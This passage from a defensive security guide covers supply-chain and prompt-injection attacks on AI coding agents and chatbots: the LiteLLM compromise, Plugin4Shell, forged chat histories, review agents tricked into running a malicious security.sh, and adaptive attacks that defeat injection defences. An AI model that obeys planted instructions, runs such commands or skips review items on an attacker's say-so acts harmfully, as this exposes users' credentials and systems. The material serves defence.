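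The malicious command was in a DNS record, outside the project, and the attacker could change it by editing the record. The script contained a line that executed whatever the record held. A scanner or reviewer could reject that line without knowing the record's contents, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in concluding that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

The demonstration has no reported success rate, and it can't show whether the error message alone would have been enough, because the project's setup instructions contained the same command. The attacker didn't strictly need the error message either. Python had to run the package's code to produce it, and that code could have opened the connection directly. The message made the attack look like a normal repair. It would let the attacker do more if the package ran in a sandbox and the agent ran the suggested command outside it.

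NVIDIA found a similar weakness in Cursor with automatic command execution switched on. The team first posted a fake bug report with a command that downloaded and ran a program. Cursor recognised the danger and refused. The team then moved the download into the installation code of a Python package and opened a pull request to add the package to the project. When asked to review open pull requests, Cursor tested the change by installing the package with a command that looked like any other installation command, and the program ran.

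Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. This would have exposed the DNS lookup in their test. Doing this in general is harder, because what a program will run may not be determined until after it starts.

### Protecting the files an agent reads

The shop can start by listing the files that its agents and editors load automatically. These include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rules, the settings folders for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code, the project's test scripts, and the agents' settings in each developer's home directory. Fogel recommends treating agent configuration in a downloaded project as untrusted executable code and reading it before opening the project in any AI tool.

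Instruction files should be read-only while packages install and tests run. Marking a file read-only isn't enough if the package runs under the developer's own account, because that account can remove the mark or replace the file. The restriction has to be enforced from outside that account, for example by a container that denies the package write access to the project's source. NVIDIA suggests managing these files centrally or using a security tool to enforce their integrity. The restriction must also cover new files, because NVIDIA's library could create an AGENTS.md where the project had none, and Codex can read such files from any folder. Some build tools write into the source folders and will need exceptions.

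The second control is to check for new or changed files after each build. A program outside the build environment compares the listed files with a version a person has reviewed, and stops the agent if anything differs. Checking only when the agent starts would have missed NVIDIA's attack, because the library wrote its file during the task. An ordinary `git status` would have shown that file, but it omits ignored files and the hooks in Git's own folder. Comparing against the latest commit isn't reliable either, because Miasma committed its files. The shop should therefore require a named person's approval for any change to the listed files, including one that appears to come from a colleague.

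Companies that use Claude Code can also set the allowManagedHooksOnly option, which blocks hooks from users, projects and plugins and leaves only those an administrator has approved. This would stop Miasma's Claude Code hook, but not its VS Code task or the text in a CLAUDE.md file.

The third control is to give the agent a fresh environment after the package has run. Codex began NVIDIA's task in a new environment, but the library then ran there and left its file where the agent would read it. The shop could instead copy the project into a disposable container, install the packages and run the tests there, and then delete the container. The agent would work elsewhere, on the reviewed files and its own edits, and receive only the test results. Its environment also needs its own home directory, or a hook planted in the developer's settings could reach the agent there.

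Test results can still contain an error message that recommends a command. If the agent runs that command, it should do so in another disposable container that has no GitHub token and cannot connect to unfamiliar addresses. These restrictions would have blocked the attacker's connection in 0DIN's demonstration, even though the agent followed the message.

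## Choosing, pinning and reviewing dependencies

Disposable containers limit the damage a malicious package can do after someone installs it. The shop also wants to keep such packages out, and the control that helps most depends on how the package gets in.

| Route | What the attacker does | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen publishing rights | Releases a malicious version of a genuine package | A lockfile and a waiting period |
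| Repository takeover | Changes the code behind a plugin that people already use | A commit hash that the installer verifies |
| Patient publisher | Publishes an honest component, then adds malicious code in an update | Review of every update |
| Impersonation | Publishes under a name that looks official | A check on who owns the name |
| A model's choice | Gets a coding agent to pick the attacker's package | A person's approval for each new package |

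### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives an application one interface to more than 100 model providers. It can usually read the application's provider keys, and many agent frameworks install it as a dependency. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

The attacker got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner its developers used to check their code for flaws. Akamai (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy with an access token stolen three weeks earlier through a badly configured GitHub workflow. On 19 March the group released a malicious version of Trivy. It also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the GitHub action that runs the scanner, so that they pointed to malicious code, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

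In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their release process. They had not pinned Trivy, so their build system ran the compromised scanner. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI, which a scanner doesn't need. This was their understanding at the time of writing, while an outside investigation was still under way.

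The attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later, bypassing the project's build system both times. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public report, notes that 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. Dholakia and Jaff confirmed that nobody had pushed malicious code to the repository's main branch, so a reviewer who read the source there that morning would not have found the malicious code.

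Both versions contained the same program for stealing credentials, but they started it differently. In 1.82.7, it was inside the file for LiteLLM's proxy server and ran when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files every time it starts and executes any line that begins with "import". The malware therefore ran whenever a Python program started in the same environment, even if that program never used LiteLLM.

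Accounts differ on whether installing 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. FutureSearch says the malware ran during installation, while StepSecurity (2026) says that installation wrote the file and the next Python process executed it. The difference is small in practice, since a build server will often start Python again within seconds.

The malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address LiteLLM's developers did not own. StepSecurity found that the malware also used any Amazon cloud credentials to download further secrets, and installed a background program that checked for new software from the attacker about every 50 minutes. If the shop had installed version 1.82.8, the malware would have stolen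 its payment and provider keys without changing any prompt.

An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the attack because a bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. An MCP server running inside Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer. Discussion on GitHub was hard to follow because bots posted most of the at least 196 comments on the issue, thanking people for fixes that didn't exist.

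Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's developers give about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are better because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it received its first report of the malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, when the quarantine would already have been in place by FutureSearch's figure. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and asks users to check anything they installed before 16:00 UTC.

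The downloads also give a rough idea of how many people let their installer choose the version. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes average about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installs took the latest release.

Developers who had never heard of LiteLLM could be exposed through other packages that depend on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and the version requirements of 2,054 of these (88%) allowed a malicious version to be installed. Most of them set a minimum version but no maximum. StepSecurity lists well-known projects that reported exposure or broken builds that day, including Microsoft's GraphRAG, DSPy and browser-use.

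### Agents with access to release credentials

TeamPCP took LiteLLM's credentials by running code in its build system, but a content attacker can sometimes reach release credentials too. Many projects now use agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes, and these agents read text that anyone can submit. In the Clinejection case, prompt injection in the agent that sorted issues for the coding tool Cline exposed a route to the credentials for publishing Cline's releases.

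Researchers at the Black Hat conference in 2026 described similar attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers ran code on the machines that ran the vendors' automated tasks, stole keys and tokens, and showed that an attacker could then compromise software for downstream users. Customers may have inherited the weakness, because the vendors had shipped them similar default settings.

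A user of the package can do little about this except notice the resulting release, but the project can run its agents and scanners separately from anything that publishes packages. Dholakia and Jaff plan to use four separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. Under that setup, the compromised scanner would have had no access to the PyPI password. The shop should do the same in its own build system, where its coding agent, test library and deployment keys might otherwise share an environment.

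### Exact versions, hashes and lockfiles

The simplest way to pin a dependency is to specify an exact version. Anyone who had pinned LiteLLM to 1.82.6 or earlier would have avoided both malicious releases. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its developers had pinned its dependencies.

However, a version number is only a label, and whoever controls it may be able to point it at different code. TeamPCP did this with 76 of Trivy's tags on GitHub, so a project pinned to one of them got the malicious code the next time it ran a scan. A content hash prevents this because the installer calculates it from the code itself. PyPI therefore recommends referring to GitHub actions by commit hash. For LiteLLM, pinning a hash would have given no more protection than pinning an exact version, because the attacker published new versions and left the old files unchanged.

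A matching hash proves only that the file is the one somebody recorded earlier. Every Python package contains a list of its own files with their hashes. StepSecurity found litellm_init.pth on that list in litellm 1.82.8 with a correct hash, because the attacker had written both the file and its entry. The shop needs hashes from a version that it examined, or at least used, before the attack.

To be secure, a lockfile must contain hashes as well as exact versions. PyPI warns that the commonly used `pip freeze` does not produce a secure lockfile, because it records versions without hashes. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` record both. A lockfile from before 24 March would have kept both malicious versions out, unless someone regenerated it while those versions were available.

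FutureSearch points out that a lockfile protects the builds of the project that owns it, but not the people who install that project as a library. If the shop's orchestration library had depended on LiteLLM, the library's lockfile would not have protected the shop, so the shop needs a lockfile of its own.

The shop's lockfile also won't cover the separate dependencies of a plugin that runs on a developer's machine, and FutureSearch got the malware through one of those dependencies. Build tools need pinning as well, including the scanner that checks the pinned packages.

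### Waiting before adopting a release

A lockfile stops helping when someone updates it. A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age, such as three days in PyPI's example.

A waiting period before installing new releases would easily have stopped the LiteLLM attack. It would also have stopped the attack on Telnyx, a library for telephone services that the same group compromised three days later, because PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours 42 minutes. A waiting period protects even developers who have pinned nothing, so it is probably the best first step for a small team. The installer uv already supports one, and PyPI expected pip to accept a setting such as "3 days" from version 26.1.

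If everyone waited to install new releases, though, malware might take longer to find. PyPI also gets warnings from outside researchers, who regularly scan new uploads, and reports from trusted researchers can automatically trigger a quarantine. That system handled the Telnyx attack. The objection still has some force because FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack by installing the package on the day of its release, when a crash on a user's machine gave the attack away.

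Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with a scanner that finds known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. This exception makes sense, but it lets a malicious release in early if the release also fixes a known flaw. A developer at the shop should read these security updates before merging them.

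A waiting period doesn't help if the malicious code stays dormant for longer than the wait. A library could do nothing malicious for a month, much as one of the relays in Liu's study waited before altering anything.

### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where a package came from, typically naming the source repository and the build process that produced it. On PyPI, attestations are used with Trusted Publishing, which removes the need for a permanent upload password. PyPI instead accepts a project's releases from one named build workflow, which receives a short-lived token.

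FutureSearch thinks Trusted Publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. This is probably right for the attack as it happened, because the compromised scanner would have found no lasting PyPI password in the environment. But LiteLLM's developers couldn't simply have switched it on, because they built their releases on the build service CircleCI, which is not among the four platforms that PyPI lists as supporting Trusted Publishing. They have since started moving that step to GitHub. The project would also have had to delete its old passwords. And if the scanner had run inside the approved release workflow, it might have altered the package before the workflow signed it.

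Attestations would have given the shop less protection than they gave the publisher. Checking for them would have blocked the malicious versions only if earlier releases had carried attestations and the shop's installer had refused any release without one. PyPI says a missing attestation would probably attract scrutiny, but someone would have to be looking for it.

LiteLLM's developers have signed their Docker images since version 1.83.0. They recommend using a commit hash rather than a release tag to fetch the public key for checking signatures, because a key fetched from a tag is only as trustworthy as the rules protecting that tag.

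An attestation also has nothing to do with intentions. A patient publisher who turns malicious will have a perfectly valid one.

### Disabled install scripts

Packages on npm can include scripts that run during installation, and malicious packages often use them. Disabling these scripts causes little disruption, although a few legitimate packages need them to compile code and will need exceptions. On PyPI, accepting only prebuilt packages has a similar effect because they contain no installation code. That restriction would have blocked the attack in which NVIDIA hid a download in a package's installation code for Cursor to run.

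Disabling install scripts would not have stopped either malicious version of LiteLLM. The code in 1.82.7 ran as part of the library, and 1.82.8 used a Python startup file, which doesn't depend on install scripts. The malicious code in the Telnyx versions also ran only when a program imported the package. An attacker who knows that victims disable install scripts can have the code run after installation instead.

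### Plugin4Shell and pins that nobody verified

Coding agents such as Claude Code install plugins from marketplaces, many of which are lists that point to code in other people's repositories. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins whose updates have no version pin or hash, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at the time. OSV's security advisory *OpenClaw B-M3* records a related problem in OpenClaw, where versions up to 2026.4.1 could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing any integrity check.

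More careful marketplaces review one snapshot of a plugin's code and pin the plugin to its commit hash, a string of 40 characters. In September 2026 the security firm AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents did not check whether they had received that snapshot. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the flaw in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot:

1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the commit hash of the approved code.
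2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch whose name is that same hash. He puts different code on the branch and makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git, the version-control program, for the hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the approved commit.

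Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same outcome. It fetched the right commit, but when it copied the code to disk, it could use a branch named FETCH_HEAD instead of that commit.

According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty step. When a marketplace approved a new version, the attacker's code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any action on their part.

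A plugin's exposure also depends on where its code is hosted. AIR's researchers note that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. A plugin on GitHub was therefore safe from the version of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, though GitHub's rule would not by itself block a branch called FETCH_HEAD.

The fix is one line of code that makes the agent check, after fetching the plugin, that the commit on disk is the pinned one, and stop if it isn't. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, no marketplace can fix this, because the check has to happen on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. By 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI without one.

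AIR's researchers built working attacks on all four agents, and the vendors' patches support their account. Help Net Security reports no case of a criminal using the flaw. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a failure to verify plugins in April, so AIR's claim that this is the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept.

The attack requires control of a repository that people trust, but AIR's other research suggests that this is realistic. A plugin that the firm wrote reached more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. The firm also counted 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that someone had taken over from their original maintainers. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, so it has an interest in these numbers, and independent counts would be welcome.

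The shop should test the pin by recording a wrong hash for a harmless package and trying to install the package. If the installation succeeds, the hash isn't protecting anything. This test wouldn't have exposed Plugin4Shell, which also needed a misleading branch name, so the shop should compare the installed files with the reviewed copy as well.

### Packages chosen by a model or published by an impostor

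A lockfile preserves bad choices of dependency as well as good ones. If a coding agent adds the attacker's package to the shop's project, the lockfile will record the package's exact hash, and every later build will install that package.

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model for help with common programming tasks, collect the package names it invents, and register one of them with malicious code inside. If another developer's agent invents the same name and tries to install it, it gets the attacker's package. A waiting period for new packages offers little protection, because the attacker can register the name months in advance.

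Text can also steer an agent towards a real package. An instruction file or a Cursor rule might present the attacker's library as the project's standard, and *Trust Me, Import This* describes skills with the same purpose. The security firm Prompt Security demonstrated this with a plugin that offered to help manage dependencies. Once a developer had installed it from an unofficial marketplace, the plugin replaced httpx, a popular library for web requests, with a substitute whenever a request to Claude Code involved httpx. The packages in the PromptMink campaign had documentation written to appeal to coding agents, which could influence an agent comparing packages even if the publisher had no access to the developer's machine or project.

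People make similar mistakes with names. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found 23 plugins on ClawHub that could run code and had names beginning with @openclaw or @clawhub, although unrelated accounts owned them. ClawHub did not check ownership for at least some official-looking prefixes, so neither users nor agents could rely on them.

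The shop can let its coding agent install anything already in the lockfile and require a person to approve every new package name. That person should start from the website of the project the package claims to belong to and follow its link to the registry, because searching the registry for a likely name can lead to an impostor. If the approval also covers new transitive dependencies, the developer will at least see how many packages come with the one she wanted.

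She may then decide not to use it. On 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python client for the model provider Mistral, along with more than 170 packages on npm. LiteLLM connects to Mistral, but it sends its requests directly over HTTP and never installs Mistral's client, according to its *Security Update* (2026) on the attack. The shop uses only a few functions of its provider's interface, so it could also call them directly over HTTP. It would then have to maintain that code itself, and it would still need a general library for web requests.

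### What to look for near a model call

Reviewers should read the package that the registry distributes as well as the source on GitHub. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers checked their last 20 clean releases by comparing each published file with the matching commit. The same comparison would have immediately exposed the startup file in 1.82.8. Some packages legitimately contain generated files that aren't in the repository, so a difference needs an explanation but doesn't prove an attack.

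A library that handles model calls can do harm with code that looks ordinary. A reviewer needs to find where the code reads or changes a prompt or response, or uses a connection, and decide whether the library's purpose explains each case.

| What the reviewer finds | Possible honest reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that replaces a function of the model client | Logging or measuring requests | Whether the wrapper passes on requests and responses unchanged |
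| Code that sets the provider's address | Support for relays or self-hosted models | Who owns the default address, and whether the package can change it later |
| Instructions or tool descriptions inside the package | A framework's standard templates | Whether a complete request contains any text that the documentation doesn't mention |
| Writes to AGENTS.md, agent settings or editor tasks | A tool for setting up coding agents | Why a library that the application uses at run time needs them |
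| A startup file, or code that starts another program | Development tools and background workers | What it runs, and whether it runs without the application asking |
| A long encoded string that the code decodes and executes | Almost none in a Python library | The decoded contents, in an isolated environment |

The shop's telemetry library would legitimately trigger the check in the first row, but its wrapper should only copy the request. A line that assigns a new value to the messages, or builds a new response instead of returning the original, needs a good explanation.

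Besides reading the library's code, the shop can send the same request through the assistant with and without the library and compare what leaves the process each time. This catches text that the library always adds, but misses changes that depend on a customer's words or on the presence of a payment key. The reviewer should therefore also look for conditions that mention environment variables, dates, host names or particular phrases.

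For plugins and skills, a reviewer has to check a longer chain of components. Red Hat gives the example of a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user approved only the installation, and a reviewer who read only the skill's instructions would miss the command, the script and the server.

### Scanners and AI reviewers

Automatic scanners are practical to run on every update. Some check packages against a list of known malware. Datadog's Supply-Chain Firewall, for example, stops `pip install` and `npm install` from fetching listed packages. These tools can't help until somebody has reported the package, which took more than an hour for LiteLLM.

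Other scanners look for suspicious features, and their results depend on where the attacker hides the code. StepSecurity notes that many tools don't flag startup files like the one in 1.82.8, and that the malware inside was a single encoded block. Scanners that read text also miss a lot. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, a simple one missed many poisoned tool descriptions. A warning is usually worth a few minutes of review, but a clean result is only weak evidence of safety.

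A scanner is also a third-party component with access to the code it checks. LiteLLM's developers lost their PyPI password through the scanner they used. The shop should pin its scanners and run them without credentials.

A language model can read a whole package and explain what it does, but the package's author can include instructions for the model in it. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute showed in July 2026 how a library could turn a security review into an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes the demonstration, which worked on Claude Code with three recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5.

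The user asks the agent to check an open-source library for security problems. The library's documentation presents a script called security.sh as part of its normal security checks. The script appears to run familiar tools, but it also starts a malicious program. A harmless source file with a matching name makes that program look like a normal build output. Both agents were in a mode where, if a model judges a command safe, it runs without the user being asked. They judged the script safe and ran it.

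Infosecurity Magazine gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. It also shows that the reviewer's judgement and the permission to run code should not both depend on the same model reading the same text. The shop can have a model review packages in a container with no credentials, no network access and no tool except one for reading files.

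Such a reviewer can still be wrong. A package could contain a comment, like the one in NVIDIA's attack on Codex, with an instruction to leave something out of the review. The shop should use the model to flag passages that deserve attention, and never treat a review with no flags as approval.

### What review costs

Careful review takes a lot of time because there is so much code to read. StepSecurity mentions that LiteLLM alone brings in hundreds of transitive dependencies. If the shop's assistant has 200 packages, each package publishes one release a month, and a developer spends 20 minutes reviewing each release, the reviews take about 67 hours a month, or nearly two working weeks for one person.

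Reading only the packages that handle prompts or payments saves time but doesn't protect the shop very well when all the libraries share a process and its access, because an attacker can use a package that nobody reads. The shop can safely read less only if it uses fewer packages or runs some of them where they can't access the keys.

A review applies only to the files that were reviewed, which the hash in the lockfile identifies, so last month's review of a dependency doesn't cover a new version. LiteLLM 1.82.6 was clean, but the next version stole credentials. AIR's researchers describe an attacker who plans for this by publishing a plugin that works as advertised until enough people have installed it.

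Most of the code stays the same in an update, so the shop can collect its updates once a month, after the waiting period, and read only the differences between the old and new published packages. For most packages the differences will be short, and a formatting library that has gained a startup file or a network connection will stand out. A developer should handle urgent security fixes separately, on the day they appear.

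## Isolating inputs and authenticating messages

A ticket plugin that has been reviewed and pinned still fetches tickets that anyone can write, and a malicious plugin that gets through review can fabricate them. The shop therefore has to decide how its model should treat text from untrusted sources. Input isolation separates that text from the developer's instructions so that the model can read it without obeying it. Authentication establishes who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it since, regardless of its content.

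### Delimiters and role labels

The simplest form of isolation puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model that nothing between them is an instruction. An attacker who knows the markers can put a false end marker in the untrusted text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the marked section. The application can prevent this by removing the marker from incoming text or by using a new random marker for each request. Even then, the model may still follow instructions that appear between the markers.

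Model providers apply this idea through role labels, training their models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. The ticket plugin's results belong in the tool role, where an injected instruction has the lowest priority.

The plugin's tool descriptions are harder to isolate because providers place them with the system prompt and offer no low-priority position for them. The shop can avoid this by writing its own descriptions of the plugin's tools and discarding the plugin's.

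### Website chatbots that let visitors choose the role

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much correct labels help. The study covers 17 third-party plugins that add a chatbot to a website, found on 10,417 sites in a public web archive from August 2024. Although they are called plugins, they do the same job as the shop's orchestration library, which is to assemble the prompt and choose the role of each message.

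Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, relied on the visitor's browser to send back the conversation history with each new message. They passed this history to the model without checking it, so a visitor, though still a content attacker, could replace the chatbot's earlier replies with his own text, labelled as the chatbot's. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages.

The researchers tried this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked the chatbots for their system prompts, 1% revealed them. A forged system message raised the share to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%.

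They then built a copy of such a chatbot, designed to sell water bottles, and tried to make it write code. On five OpenAI models with a loosely worded system prompt, the attack succeeded in 98% of runs from the system role, 52% from the assistant role and none from the user role. A system prompt that explicitly prohibited coding cut the system-role success rate to 24%.

Stricter system prompts did not protect the chatbot's tools. An attacker using forged system messages sent a malicious link through a notification tool in 30% of runs with the loosest prompt and 60% with the strictest. When the attacker's message had the user role, all three Gemini models in the study misused the tool in every run, so labelling the message correctly did not protect them against this attack.

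Some plugins also mislabelled text from the websites themselves. Fifteen could collect text from a site's pages, including customers' reviews, and seven of those put it in the system role. On 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping sites, the chatbot could repeat details from reviews, so a malicious review might have reached the model.

Kaya and colleagues tested this risk on their own copy, using a review that contained an instruction to search for a competitor's products. Across 11 models, the attack succeeded in about 40% of runs when the software added the review to the system prompt, and in 13% when it placed the review in the tool role. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction in nine of ten runs with the system prompt and one of ten with the tool role. Enclosing the review in tags made almost no difference when it was part of the system prompt.

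These models are old, so the rates are out of date. But the comparison is a good reason for the shop to check which role its orchestration library gives to tickets, since using the right one adds no expense. The shop can also leave out text that the model doesn't need. The researchers built a tool that finds the parts of a web page written by users, so that a chatbot can ignore them. It made one mistake across 30 pages from ten sites and cost about five cents a page.

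The team reported the forged-history flaw to all eight developers in October 2024. By December, the most widely used plugin had moved its conversation history to a server. The developer of another plugin said that some customers' workflows depended on changing messages, and only added a warning to the logs.

### Models trained to ignore instructions in data

Developers of open models can go further and train a model to treat one part of its input as data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) reserved special tokens to mark where the prompt and the data begin, and filtered those tokens out of incoming data so that an attacker can't forge a boundary. They then trained the model on examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct answer ignored that instruction.

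On versions of Llama and Mistral, StruQ reduced the success rate to below 2% for every hand-written attack tested. Automated attacks succeeded more often. One method, which uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters, still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that StruQ was not fully secure.

Later work kept the approach but changed the training. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends it from two levels to several and introduced the ranking of system, user and tool messages. SecAlign trains a model on a mixture of ordinary and malicious inputs. DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to a prompt, so developers can turn on the protection only where they need it.

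A filter, by contrast, works without changing the main model. It is usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injected instruction. The shop could put one between the ticket plugin and the prompt without switching providers.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Most early tests of these defences used fixed lists of known attacks. An attacker who knows about a defence can keep changing the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored the results and used the most promising candidates to write the next set. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

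| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with delimiters and tells the model how to treat it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injected instructions | 96% |
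| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter incoming text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 71% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. The human competitors succeeded in every scenario they attempted.

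Many of the successful texts contained nothing that looked like an attack. One described a company policy that required an agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. An attacker could similarly write a ticket claiming that the shop's returns policy requires a small test refund before the real one. A filter strict enough to block that ticket would also block many legitimate ones.

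Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many attempts and detailed feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. A customer who sends the shop one strange ticket after another has neither advantage and would probably attract attention. The ticket plugin's author is better placed because he can install the same filter, buy access to the same model and practise on his own computer until a ticket works. He may not know the shop's exact system prompt, but his plugin gives him many chances to try again.

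Results from 2026 do not settle whether newer models have overcome the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli found a low attack success rate on Claude Fable 5, but they used fixed scenarios, the kind of test that proved misleading for the earlier defences. *MCP-ITP* tested its automatically adapted tool descriptions on other models. The shop should use the tool role and perhaps a filter, because both stop careless attacks with little overhead, but it should assume that a determined plugin author will sometimes succeed.

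### A library that chooses the labels

All of this assumes that honest code applies the labels. Chen and colleagues say so explicitly: their attacker can change the data but not the prompt. If *p* is the developer's prompt and *d* is a ticket, an honest application sends

system(*p*) ‖ tool(*d*).

A malicious library that handles the request can send

system(*p* ‖ *a*) ‖ tool(*d*),

where *a* is the attacker's instruction. The labels are now correct in form and wrong in fact. A model with better training in the role hierarchy may be more likely to obey *a*, because the instruction arrives with the developer's authority. The malicious chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested got past delimiters in the same way.

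A filter in the same process fails too, because the telemetry library can replace it or change a ticket after the filter approves it.

Isolation is also poorly suited to defending against changes to the response. Luo and colleagues tested delimiters and sandwiching against their tampering relay, using Claude Opus 4.6 on office tasks. The relay's success rate fell from 75% to 53% with delimiters and 52% with sandwiching. The agent completed 72% and 69% of its users' tasks, respectively, compared with 87% when there was neither a defence nor an attacker. Neither method detected any of the altered code.

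Unlike a filter that must judge unfamiliar text, the shop knows what its own system prompt should contain. A program outside the assistant's process can compare the prompt in each outgoing request with an approved copy and stop the request if they differ. This check would catch *a* even if it looked innocent, but it would miss a change to a ticket, because tickets have no approved copy unless someone authenticates them at their source.

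### Signing what goes into a prompt

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the message changes, the signature no longer matches. Signatures would have stopped the forged chatbot histories, and Kaya and colleagues recommend them for plugins that can't keep the history on a server. The server would sign each genuine message before sending it to the browser, and reject any message that came back without a valid signature.

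This works against a visitor, who doesn't have the server's key, but not against a malicious plugin, which runs on the server and could sign any message.

In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a broader system for agents, which they compare to the way HTTPS secures web traffic. A module labels each input with its source and a hash of its contents. The application can reject an input whose hash doesn't match, and keep the hashes as a record for investigators. The system also adds instructions for the model to distrust text in certain tags. Ordinary code checks the hashes, but the tags and instructions, like delimiters, work only if the model follows them.

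Neelou and colleagues report no measurements, so there is little reason yet to expect their tags to work better than the ones adaptive attacks defeated. The hashes also need a secret key, because anyone can compute an ordinary hash of altered text. If the module runs inside the shop's assistant, the telemetry library can read the key, or change a ticket before the module hashes it. The framework's list of limitations covers extra token use, misconfiguration and small models that may misunderstand the rules, but not a malicious component in the same process.

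*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) authenticates permissions instead of text. It attaches a statement of the user's current permissions to each request, with a cryptographic key to reveal tampering. When the model requests an action, the server checks the permissions before running it. If they are insufficient, the server refuses or asks the user to confirm their identity. An injected instruction might still cause the model to request a forbidden action, but the server would not run it.

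In the shop, the login service could state that a customer may receive a refund for one order, up to its price. It should sign this statement together with the order number and a session number, so that nobody can reuse it in another conversation. As Chan points out, the method can't stop a harmful action that the permissions allow. For example, if the statement doesn't name the receiving account, a malicious ticket could still redirect a permitted refund.

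### Signing the model's response

Signed prompts don't protect against a relay that changes the model's answer. Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to address this. It adds a signing gateway in front of the model and a small program, called a shim, beside the agent.

1. The gateway takes the parts of the response that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls, in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the response ended.
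2. It converts them to a standard form, so that harmless changes in spacing or field order don't matter.
3. It signs a hash of the result, along with details of the conversation.
4. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
5. The shim repeats the calculation and passes the tool calls to the agent only if everything matches.

The signed record is

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

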